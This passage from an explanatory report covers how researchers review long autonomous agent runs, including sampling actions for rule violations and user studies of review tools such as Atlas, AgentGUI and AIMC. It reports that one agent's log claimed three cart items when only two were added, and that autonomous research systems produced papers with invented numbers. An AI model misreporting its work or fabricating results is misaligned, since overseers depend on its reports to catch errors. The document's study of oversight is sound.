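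For the night run, the researcher could read the list of serious events, a one-line summary of each experiment and 100 random actions in about an hour and a half. If any of those actions broke a rule, the researcher should search the whole log for similar cases.

Evidence also accumulates across runs. After 300 fully checked nights with no violations, the chance of a violation on any given night is below about 1%, with the same 95% confidence. This holds only if the model, the harness and the type of work have stayed the same, and few teams keep one model for 300 nights.

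### Tools for catching up on a run

Reviewers also have to understand what the agent decided and why. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents daily or almost daily. Most needed at least an hour to make sense of a run. One spent 30 to 60 minutes on runs that had lasted 5 to 30 minutes.

Their tool, Atlas, shows a finished run as a tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, with the agent's reasons for each. Each result links back to the decision that produced it. This could help a reviewer find an important choice in the middle of a long run. In one of their examples, an agent adopts a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers, which affects how a reader should interpret its findings.

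Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and another in a standard workspace with a chat and files. They reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work less demanding. These are the participants' own impressions, so they do not show whether Atlas helps people catch a bad decision.

In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, which displays a run as timelines and activity feeds, and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. The participants knew what to look for because they had been given specific questions, but someone reviewing an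 overnight run often doesn't.

Finding errors is closer to a reviewer's real job. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three experiments, with 12 people each, on how people find errors made by an agent that works through a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

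For the last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but a team should not assume that a clearer display makes its reviews more reliable.

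Other tools help people decide what to read when agents produce more papers than anyone can review. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) maps 103 papers from an autonomous research system by topic, review score and novelty, so that a person can start with the most promising. The review scores came from an AI, and the novelty measure is based on how rare a paper's keywords are. Experts in the relevant fields have not yet evaluated the tool. The AutoResearchClaw results suggest a risk that papers with invented numbers will score well and appear among the most promising. A team could reduce that risk by checking the numbers in every paper before drawing the map.
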